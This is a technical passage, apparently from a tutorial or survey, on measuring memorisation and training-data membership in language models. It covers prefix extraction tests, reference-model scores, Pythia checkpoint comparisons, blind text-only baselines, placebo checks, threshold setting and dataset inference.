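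A single wrong token fails this test, so its results are fragile. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences they drew from a published list of those that Pythia models can complete. Only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers and software. The wording of the prefix also matters. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced tokens in the prefixes of passages that Pythia had memorised. The overlap between the model's continuation and the real one fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who copies the prefix from a different edition may therefore miss a memorised passage.

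An exact continuation can also be misleading, because some passages are easy to predict. A model can continue a numbered list or a table of dates it has never seen. Licences are a less obvious case. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (Rupa and Andy, 2026) reports that even the smallest model in the main Pythia suite, with 70 million parameters, reproduces the opening of the MIT licence almost word for word. As with the licences in the GPT-2 study, this is almost no help in telling whether the model trained on a particular file. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, adds that a model that seems to have memorised a text from a single exposure has often just reconstructed a template.

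A reference model helps to separate these cases. Suppose the target gives each token of a 50-token continuation a probability of 0.9, so the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the reference gives each token 0.88, it gives the whole continuation 0.17%. The log-probabilities then differ by only 1.1 nats, which a single exposure or a slightly weaker reference could explain. If the reference gives each token 0.3, it gives the whole continuation 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and the difference is 55 nats. This difference in log-probability is the ordinary reference score, computed on the continuation alone.

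Another option is to compare the same model's results on text it was trained on and text it was not. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports such a comparison for OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ends. Given a 50-token prefix, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. The true share may be somewhat higher, because newer text tends to be harder to predict. When the continuation was 50 tokens long, the model reproduced it for 0.74% of the training passages and for one later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data.

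### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied a version of the prefix test to 200 books and 14 models. Instead of checking one greedy continuation, they calculated the probability that the model would generate the real one. For a window of 100 tokens, the extraction probability is

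p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉).

One pass through the model gives the probabilities of all 50 tokens in the continuation, so the tester doesn't need to generate any text. Cooper and colleagues kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, as text-generation software often does. They counted a continuation as extracted if p, the product of the 50 probabilities, was at least 0.1%, which requires a geometric mean of about 87% per token.

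The window moves through each book 10 characters at a time, because nobody outside the developer knows where the training sequences began. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted continuation. The 40-token limit suits a study of what a model will output, but not a reference score. If any token falls outside the reference model's top 40, the continuation has a probability of zero, and its logarithm is undefined, so a tester comparing two models should use the full probabilities.

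All 200 books came from Books3. The study includes Pythia 12B because its training data, the Pile, contains Books3, and groups it with Meta's Llama models, which also trained on that collection. The table shows coverage of a very popular book and a less famous one at three thresholds for p:

| Model | Book | p ≥ 1% | p ≥ 10% | p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
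| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Pythia can reproduce almost none of *Harry Potter*, although the book is in Books3. A failed extraction is therefore poor evidence that a text was absent from the training data. Llama 3.1 70B is nearly six times as large as Pythia 12B and was trained on about 50 times as many tokens, which probably included many quotations from *Harry Potter* on websites. All three models reproduce small amounts of *Sandman Slim*, but these may be mostly copyright notices, which the researchers could extract from many of the books.

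An average over a whole collection can hide individual books that a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and *1984*. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D" and given the chapter headings, it generated a near-exact copy of the whole of *Harry Potter*.

Across more than 40% of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B gives some 50-token continuation a probability of at least 50%, while Pythia gives none as much as 1%. The difference is at least 3.9 nats, or 0.08 per token, so Pythia would be a usable reference for a book that the target has memorised this strongly, even though Pythia trained on it too. The difference could still reflect Llama's greater ability, so the tester also needs to know how well Llama predicts books it has never seen.

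Cooper and colleagues tested whether a model's general ability could explain high probabilities, using four books published in 2025, after Llama 3.1's training data ends. On one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no continuation reached even 10⁻¹³%, a trillionth of their threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. General ability therefore cannot explain probabilities of 50%.

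They also ran the test on Microsoft's Phi-4, whose developers did not train it on whole in-copyright books. Phi-4 gave high probabilities to only four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, even with prefixes of up to 800 tokens. These included verses from the King James Bible and a passage from Barack Obama's speech at the 2004 Democratic convention, which Phi-4 had very likely seen elsewhere. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce much more of the book.

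Phi-4 is an imperfect control for two reasons. First, a model can train on excerpts from a book even if the whole book is not in its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) warns that it is often hard to be sure a passage was absent from the training data, even when some of that data is known. Second, Phi-4 differs from Llama in much more than its exposure to books. It has only 14 billion parameters, so it would probably have memorised less than Llama 3.1 70B from the same data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) therefore calls changing the model a weaker control than testing the same model on books outside its training data.

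*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses the stronger control to set a separate threshold for each book. The researchers paired four books with later ones by the same authors. They removed quotations of older works from the later books, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the book paired with *The Hunger Games* quotes repeatedly. They then took the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining passage of each later book. The resulting thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the earlier study's 0.1%.

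By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, so a model can memorise a passage that no user will ever see in its output.

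### Counterfactual memorisation

Counterfactual memorisation is the average score of models trained with a text minus the average score of models trained without it. It can also be calculated from the prefix test, by scoring an exact continuation as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose that 98% of models trained with a source file can complete the licence at its top, as can 97% of models trained without the file. The licence's counterfactual memorisation is then 0.01, although nearly every model passes the prefix test.

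Lesci and colleagues point out that using the prefix test alone means assuming the second average is zero. This is reasonable for long, complicated passages, which a model has almost no chance of completing by luck. For short or simple passages, the assumption leads the test to count easy completions as memorisation.

### Using Pythia's own checkpoints

Lesci and colleagues estimated memorisation in the finished Pythia models without training any new ones. They used a method from economics called difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time when only one of them receives a treatment. Here the treatment is training on a group of texts, and the comparison group consists of held-out texts that the model never trained on. The estimate at checkpoint c is

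effect = (Tᶜ − Tᵇ) − (Hᶜ − Hᵇ),

where T is the average log-likelihood of the training texts, H is that of the held-out texts, and b is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the group.

Suppose the log-probability of the training texts rises from −2.60 to −2.52 nats per token over this period, and that of the held-out texts from −2.70 to −2.66. The training texts gained 0.08, but the held-out texts gained 0.04 because the model was improving in general. The effect of training on the texts is therefore 0.04. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would give 0.14, because the training texts were easier from the start.

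This method in effect uses an earlier checkpoint as the reference and corrects for its having less training. The correction assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the texts being tested, their average log-likelihood would have changed by as much as that of the held-out texts. This is plausible for Pythia because EleutherAI shuffled the data and held out a random sample. The assumption could easily fail if a tester compared, say, source code with news articles while the model was still getting better at code. The method also assumes that training on the texts has no effect before it happens.

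Lesci and colleagues scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones with the deduplicated Pythia models, using checkpoints from every 1,000 steps up to step 95,000. Larger models retained more, and their average effect stopped shrinking after about 25,000 further steps. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from much smaller models, such as the one with 410 million parameters. The two smallest models were less useful for this, possibly because their training was unstable.

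The immediate effect of training on a text rose and fell with the learning rate. The researchers suggest that large updates store new text more strongly but also overwrite older text faster, which would explain why the most recent batches had the largest effect at the end of the first pass. OLMo 2 showed a similar trade-off in its final training stage. Estimates for the mislabelled 2.8-billion-parameter deduplicated model may be unreliable, because the sequences assigned to a given step are probably wrong.

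The method gives only group averages. It also requires saved checkpoints, a record of the training order and comparable held-out texts, so a tester cannot apply it to a commercial model.

### Counting memorised bits

*How much do language models memorize?* measures memorisation as the amount of space the target model would save when compressing a text, beyond what a reference model could save. A model that gives a text probability p can compress it to about −log₂ p bits, so

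memorised bits = log₂ max(p_target, p_reference) − log₂ p_reference.

The number of memorised bits is the reference score in bits, before dividing by length, if the target predicts the text better than the reference does, and zero otherwise. Text B in the earlier example was encoded in 520 nats with the target and 640 with the reference, so the target had memorised 120 nats, or 173 bits. With a better reference that encoded the text in 560 nats, the figure would drop to 58 bits, and with one that encoded it in 500, it would be zero. The number of memorised bits therefore depends on the reference as well as on the target and the text.

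The researchers first avoided this problem by training small models on random strings. A string of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains exactly 704 bits of information, and a model can compress it only by memorising it. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, Pythia 12B could store about 5.4 gigabytes, less than 1% of the Pile. This is a large extrapolation, since the models in that experiment had at most 20 million parameters.

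Real text has no known true probability, so the researchers used two kinds of reference model. The first had the same number of parameters as the target but was trained on the full dataset, while the target was trained on only part of it. Measured against this reference, larger targets memorised more, and targets memorised fewer bits per text as their training sets grew. The second, called the oracle, was whichever model predicted the evaluation data best, and it could be much larger than the target. With the oracle, the number of bits counted as memorised first rose with the size of the training set, as the target learned things about its few texts that the oracle had not. It then fell because the target was starting to learn general patterns, which the oracle predicted better.

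Both references have problems that also arise in membership tests. The same-size reference is trained on the full dataset, which includes the target's training texts, so it may have memorised some of them, which would lower the count. As the target's training set approaches the full dataset, the two models become nearly the same and the count must approach zero, however much the target has memorised. A large oracle can also hide memorisation, because it may predict a text better than the target does even if the target has memorised a few phrases in it.

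Setting negative values to zero causes the opposite error, overstating memorisation. If neither model trained on the texts, and the target and reference differ only by chance, by 10 bits in either direction equally often, the average is still 5 memorised bits per text. A tester using this measure should also run it on known non-members and subtract their average.

The paper also reports that, once the training set was large enough, models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The researchers had removed duplicates and concluded that all successful completions came from generalisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* disputes this, arguing that some supposedly unseen passages had near copies in the training data. It adds that a negative result with one extraction method is not evidence about other methods. The papers agree that a completion rate means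 little until the researcher has measured the rate on unseen text.

### Matched controls on Pythia

Eichin and colleagues compared sequences that Pythia models can complete with sequences they cannot, matching the groups on how often each sequence occurs in the training data. Sequences in one pair of groups occurred up to five times, and those in the other pair occurred more often. The researchers removed code and passages with repeated phrases, and each group had 32 sequences.

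In the 1-billion-parameter model, the rarer memorised sequences already had lower losses than their controls by step 1,000 of 143,000. The researchers take this as a sign that much memorisation happens early in training. But a sequence that occurs five times in the training data had less than a 4% chance of having appeared by then. Most of this early gap probably arose because the sequences were easier to predict or had near copies in the data. Matching the controls to the memorised sequences on loss at an early checkpoint, as well as on number of copies, would help to separate difficulty from memorisation.

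Earlier exposure can also complicate experiments on fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of fine-tuning sequences memorised ranged from 0.015% for FineWeb, a collection of web pages, to 4.6% for the Enron emails. One of the models, Pythia-1.4B, had already trained on Enron emails in the Pile. It may therefore have memorised some of them during pretraining rather than fine-tuning, although the researchers attribute much of the memorisation of emails to duplicated and templated text.

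Rupa and Andy looked for memorisation in Pythia's internal activations instead of its output. They paraphrased texts that Pythia can recite, such as the MIT licence, keeping the style and length similar. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the originals from the paraphrases using the activations, and tested the classifier on a text it had not seen. Since a classifier can often tell two texts apart for reasons unrelated to memorisation, they repeated the test with two sets of paraphrases that the model had not memorised, and subtracted the accuracy on this second test from the accuracy on the first.

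In an experiment with seven texts, the remaining gap for Pythia-70M averaged 0.323 across the model's layers. An untrained copy of the model, with random weights, had an average gap of 0.188, more than half as large. Training did add to the gap, since the untrained model's gap disappeared by the last layer, while the trained model's was largest in the middle layers, at 0.643. But without the untrained model as a reference, the whole 0.323 would have looked like memorisation.

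## Checks to run before reporting a result

A membership test can get a high AUC without detecting membership. The checks below catch the usual causes. The first one needs only the texts. If it fails, the tester should replace the non-members before going on.

| Check | Error it exposes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train a classifier on the texts alone | Members and non-members differ in date, topic or format | The classifier separates them without using the target |
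| 2. Score texts of known status | Overlap, a reversed sign, or a reference too weak to help | The reference alone separates the groups, or the reference score does no better than zlib |
| 3. Run a placebo | Familiarity mistaken for membership | The test flags texts that the target cannot have seen |
| 4. Repeat with other references | A result that depends on one model | The effect shrinks or changes sign |
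| 5. Set thresholds within each kind of text, on separate data | An understated false-positive rate | Too many fresh non-members exceed the threshold |
| 6. Calculate how many flags would be correct | A low false-positive rate mistaken for reliability | Most flagged texts are non-members |

### Classify the texts without the target

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. They built simple classifiers that never queried a target model. On every dataset, a classifier did at least slightly better than the best published test:

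| Dataset | Measure | Best published test | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA: Wikipedia before 2017 and from 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA: older books and books from 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Wikipedia: the Pile and August 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| arXiv: the Pile and August 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv: all earlier papers and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
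| arXiv: February and March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI: image captions | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the classifiers' margins over the published tests are too small to matter, but even a tie undermines those tests, because they had access to the model and the classifiers did not. The 0.796 on Wikipedia is the score with StableLM as the reference model in Duan and colleagues' experiment with dates, so using a reference model doesn't protect a test from this problem.

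The classifiers were crude. On WikiMIA, checking each text for dates from 2023 or later caught 52.3% of members. For the arXiv papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if it cited nothing from 2022 or later. The Gutenberg classifier used details such as web links ending in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones. When Das and colleagues gave it only the text of the books, it still caught 16.6% of members.

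Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, describe a version that is easy to copy:

1. Take equal numbers of members and non-members, and set aside 20% of the texts.
2. In the other 80%, count every word that occurs in at least 5% of the texts.
3. Train a random forest, a classifier that combines many small decision trees, to predict membership from these counts. They used 500 trees.
4. Measure its AUC on the texts set aside, and repeat with other random splits.
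5. List the words that contributed most to the predictions.

The last step often identifies the fault. The words most useful to the classifier were years on WikiMIA, and on BookMIA they included "didn" and "wasn", which suggests that the two groups of books formatted contractions differently. The classifier's AUC was 0.988 on 32-token WikiMIA excerpts. When Takahashi and Ishihara tested their software on excerpts of the same length, the best membership test scored 0.968, so that score is not evidence that the test detects membership.

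The same check explains some of the odd results from filtering out non-members with high overlap. On Duan and colleagues' strictly filtered PubMed Central texts, the word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.783, almost the same as the plain loss test's 0.780. Its AUC was 0.860 on GitHub files, but between 0.481 and 0.551 on random, unfiltered samples from the Pile.

The groups may still differ when a word-count classifier has an AUC near 0.5, because a better classifier might find a difference that word counts miss. If the classifier does separate the groups, subtracting its AUC from the test's AUC doesn't correct for their differences, because the test may be using some that the classifier missed.

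### What remains when the groups match

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Pythia's training order to get well-matched groups. It takes the checkpoint at step 97,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the deduplicated Pile, and treats sequences from earlier steps as members and those from later steps as non-members. EleutherAI had shuffled the data, so the groups should differ only by chance. The Pile's held-out sample is a slightly worse match for these models, because EleutherAI deduplicated only the training portion. Anyone copying the design should take non-members only from steps before about 98,700, when the second pass begins.

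Text-only classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on these groups. Six published membership tests that use no reference model had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None was significantly better than chance.

*OLMo-Detect*, the October 2026 benchmark from Shi and colleagues, reports somewhat more positive results. It covers nine kinds of text from three stages of OLMo 2's training. On each kind, a word-count classifier had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52. The 15 tests that needed no labelled examples had an average AUC of 0.58, and the best averaged 0.68.

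Much of that success came from three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems. The eight strongest tests averaged an AUC of 0.86 on these and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition doesn't seem to be the reason, because the strongest tests had an AUC of 0.62 on the benchmark's web pages, which occurred nine times each in the training data on average, and 0.74 on one of the mathematics sets, which occurred only 1.5 times. Some of the groups are small. With 150 web pages on each side, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.033, so the text-only check could miss a modest difference.

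Meeus and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the deduplicated Pythia-6.9B and included a reference model, Llama 2. On six kinds of text from the Pile, the ratio of the two models' losses had an AUC of 0.503 to 0.537. It beat plain loss on all six, but never by more than 0.020. A tester who gets an AUC of 0.8 on ordinary pretraining text should therefore suspect a problem with the non-members before believing the result.

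### Score texts of known status

Next, the tester needs some texts that the target certainly trained on and some that it certainly did not. The tester should first score these texts with the reference alone. The two groups should be about equally predictable, giving an AUC near 0.5. If the reference predicts the members better, it may have trained on them, or they may be easier to predict. Banaei and colleagues' comparison of LaTeX and PDF papers failed this check because a model that had trained on neither group separated them.

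The reference score should be higher for members. An AUC clearly below 0.5 suggests that the sign is reversed or that the reference has memorised the members more than the target has. If the AUC is no better than zlib's, the reference adds nothing.

The tester should repeat the check on several draws of texts and report the range, because the result can vary between draws. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tried Min-K% on different random subsets of the Pile's training and held-out text, and the AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7.

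For a commercial target, the tester may have no texts whose membership is certain. They can instead run the same procedure on an open model with public training data, such as OLMo 2. This will catch mistakes in the procedure, but it can't show that the test works equally well on the commercial model.

### Run a placebo

In a placebo test, the tester replaces the candidates with texts that the target cannot have seen and changes nothing else. Maini and colleagues did this with WikiMIA, replacing the members with Wikipedia text that EleutherAI had held out of Pythia's training and keeping the non-members, which date from 2023 onwards. Min-K% still had an AUC of about 0.7, close to its result with the real members, because it had been detecting the age of the articles.

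The placebo texts should differ from the non-members in the same way as the candidates do. If the candidates are two years older than the non-members, the placebo texts should be too. Randomly splitting one set of unseen articles into placebo texts and non-members checks the arithmetic but can't reveal a mismatch in date or topic between the candidates and the non-members.

If such texts are hard to find, an alternative is to keep the real candidates and replace the target with an older model. Suppose the candidates are news articles from 2024 and the non-members are from 2026. Llama 2's main training data ends in September 2022, so it trained on neither. If the reference score still separates the two groups with Llama 2 as the target, something other than membership is causing the separation. If the score doesn't separate them, the result is less conclusive, because Llama 2, unlike the newer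 target, also wasn't trained on other text about the events of 2024.

A placebo result has its own sampling error. If the candidates score 0.030 nats per token above the non-members and the placebo texts score 0.010 above their own non-members, the remaining effect is 0.020. If the two figures come from separate texts and each has a standard error of 0.014, the standard error of the difference is 0.020, so the effect could easily be zero.

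*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows how much variation between random splits can affect a p-value. The paper looks for signs of benchmark contamination in a model's internal activations and subtracts a placebo measurement. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, but when Braun repeated the placebo measurement with different random splits, it varied more than the test had allowed for. After accounting for this, the p-value was 0.0745.

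### Repeat with other references

The tester should repeat the comparison with at least one reference of a different size and one trained on different data. In this invented example, the candidates are news articles from 2022, and the figures show how far they score above matched non-members:

| Reference | Difference (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.034 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.002 |

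The two Pythia models give similar results, so the reference's size probably isn't causing the effect. But they were trained on the same data, so an error from that data could affect both. OLMo 2 was trained on newer text and gives almost no difference. Its training data may include the candidates, which would cancel real evidence of membership. Or it may predict text about the events of 2022 roughly as well as the target does, in which case the Pythia results reflected the target's exposure to that year's news.

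OLMo 2's training data is public, so the tester can search it. If it doesn't contain the candidates or near copies of them, familiarity is the more likely explanation. Either way, the report should give all three figures, because their average, 0.022, would hide the disagreement between them and look the same as the effect of one exposure.

The report should also identify any individual document that exceeds the threshold with one reference model but not with another.

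### Set thresholds on separate data

A tester who tries several scores and references, and then sets the threshold on the same texts, will tend to understate the false-positive rate. The tester should therefore split the non-members into one group for choosing the method, one for setting the threshold, and one for checking it. When non-members are scarce, the groups can rotate between these roles. Banaei and colleagues set thresholds on four-fifths of their pairs and tested the remaining fifth, and repeated this five times. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the measured rate was 1.01%.

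Each kind of text needs its own threshold, which quickly uses up the available non-members. Suppose a tester has 100 non-member blog posts and sets the threshold so that only one exceeds it. There is about a one-in-five chance that more than 3% of all such posts would exceed it. With 1,000 posts and ten above the threshold, there is about a 1% chance that more than 2% of all such posts would exceed it.

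If there are too few non-members for a 1% threshold, the tester should report a looser one or test the texts as a collection.

### How prevalence changes a verdict

Suppose a test catches 10% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and 2% of the candidates are members. Among 10,000 candidates, it flags 20 of the 200 members and 98 of the 9,800 non-members. Only 20 of the 118 flagged texts, or about 17%, are members. In general,

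share of flags that are correct = (m × TPR) / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR),

where m is the share of candidates that are members. The table applies this formula to the same test and to the 3.8% that Banaei and colleagues got with a nearly exact counterfactual:

| Members among candidates | Correct flags, 10% TPR | Correct flags, 3.8% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 79% |
| 10% | 53% | 30% |
| 2% | 17% | 7% |
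| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% |

Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the top row. A tester working on a real model rarely knows the true share of members, so the report should give results for a plausible range of shares.

A stricter threshold helps only if the tester can measure its false-positive rate. If 2% of the tested examples are members and the test has a true-positive rate of 10%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 9,300 for 95% of flags to be correct. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 28,000 known non-members, none of them above the threshold.

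Another approach is to limit the expected share of flagged documents that are non-members, as *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) proposes. This avoids presenting a list made up mostly of non-members, but the list may be empty. When Banaei and colleagues set the limit at 5% and members made up 5% or less of the candidates, they flagged essentially none of the members when screening all kinds of document together.

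### Test a collection instead

A publisher usually cares whether a developer used its archive, and a test can pool weak evidence from many articles to answer that. Maini and colleagues call this dataset inference. Their procedure needs a suspect set, such as published articles, and a comparison set of private texts from the same distribution:

1. Divide each set into two parts, A and B.
2. Score every text with many membership tests. They used 52, including comparisons with reference models.
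3. On the A parts, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts.
4. Apply it to the B parts, which gives each text one combined score.
5. Use a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members, on average, than the comparison texts.

They repeated this with ten random divisions and combined the p-values. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 1,000 texts in each set, the combined p-value was below 0.1 for all 20 parts of the Pile they tested. For more than half the parts, about 100 texts were enough. When they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts, no p-value fell below 0.1.

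That placebo used only 500 texts per set, and both sets came from the same random sample. It shows that the procedure works when the sets match, which is the condition most likely to fail in a real dispute. Many of the p-values for real members were surprisingly small, at 10⁻³⁰ or below. With 1,000 texts per set, this corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.64 for single texts, well above what most tests get on random samples from the Pile. Combining 52 scores may explain the higher AUC, but a tester who gets such a strong result should run the text-only classifier on the same texts.

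The number of texts needed depends heavily on the reference. Thirteen matched pairs were enough in the OLMo 2 experiment, but only with a nearly exact counterfactual. Dataset inference also needs the target's losses, which commercial services may not provide. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a version that works without them, by fine-tuning the target on part of the suspect set and measuring how much its output changes. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works without probabilities, but may fail if the developer trained on less than half of the set.

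### The objection to non-members chosen afterwards

A test can pass all of these checks and still face an objection from Zhang, Das and colleagues, who argue that a false-positive rate measured on other texts can't support an accusation that a model trained on a particular text. In their extreme example, models that never trained on that text have a very low loss on it half the time, by chance, but always have a high loss on every other unseen text. A test that flags low loss would then have a false-positive rate of zero on the other texts and 50% on the text in question.

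They also reject the private comparison texts that Maini and colleagues suggest, such as unpublished drafts. A final version usually differs in quality from its drafts, and publishing it changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because so many websites mention him, and the test would wrongly flag the published version as training data.

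Texts from just before and just after the target's cut-off are a closer match. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023, on either side of OpenLLaMA's cut-off, and word counts separated the two months with an AUC of only 0.534. But this design can test only texts from the last month or so before the cut-off. Zhang, Das and colleagues add that the developer may have collected a source before that period, in which case none of the candidate texts are members.

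The most convincing check is to decide at random, before training, which texts go into the training data. Banaei and colleagues did this with a coin flip for each pair, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) randomly assigned dialogues to different conditions within a single training run. Such experiments show how well a test works on the model in question, but an outsider can't run one on a finished commercial model.

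An owner can do something similar with canaries, which are planted random strings such as nine-digit identifiers. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends holding back other canaries from the same distribution to serve as non-members. The planted canary must be chosen truly at random. It must also not influence other pages, so Zhang, Das and colleagues suggest hiding it in a web page's code. They also accept evidence from watermarks, which are statistical patterns an owner adds to the text, and from the extraction of long, distinctive passages.

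Canaries can be hard to detect. Meeus and colleagues analysed an experiment in which researchers had inserted canaries (made-up passages) into the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. With Llama 2 as the reference, the AUC was 0.542 for passages repeated 10 times, 0.617 for 100 times and 0.704 for 1,000 times. Loss alone, without a reference model, gave an AUC of only 0.592 at 1,000 repeats. Llama 2 had also generated the passages, which may have affected its usefulness as a reference.

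A reference test can still provide evidence about texts already published without canaries, especially about a collection of them. Its false-positive rate depends on the assumption that the non-members are a fair substitute for the candidates, so a report should state that assumption next to the rate.

### What to state about the reference

Takahashi and Ishihara's software saves the settings of each run and, if asked, the score of every text, which makes much of this easy to record. A report should state:

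- **Identity:** the reference's exact name, version, training step and weight checksum.
- **Training data:** what it trained on, when that text ends, and what a search found for both the candidates and the non-members.
- **Scoring:** both models' tokenisers, the window length, the numerical precision, the unit, and which direction indicates membership.
- **Selection:** every reference tried, how the tester chose the main one, and the results for all of them.
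- **Checks:** the AUC of the text-only classifier, the AUC of the reference alone, and the placebo result.
- **Thresholds:** the source and number of non-members for each kind of text, and the share of flags expected to be correct over a range of prevalences.
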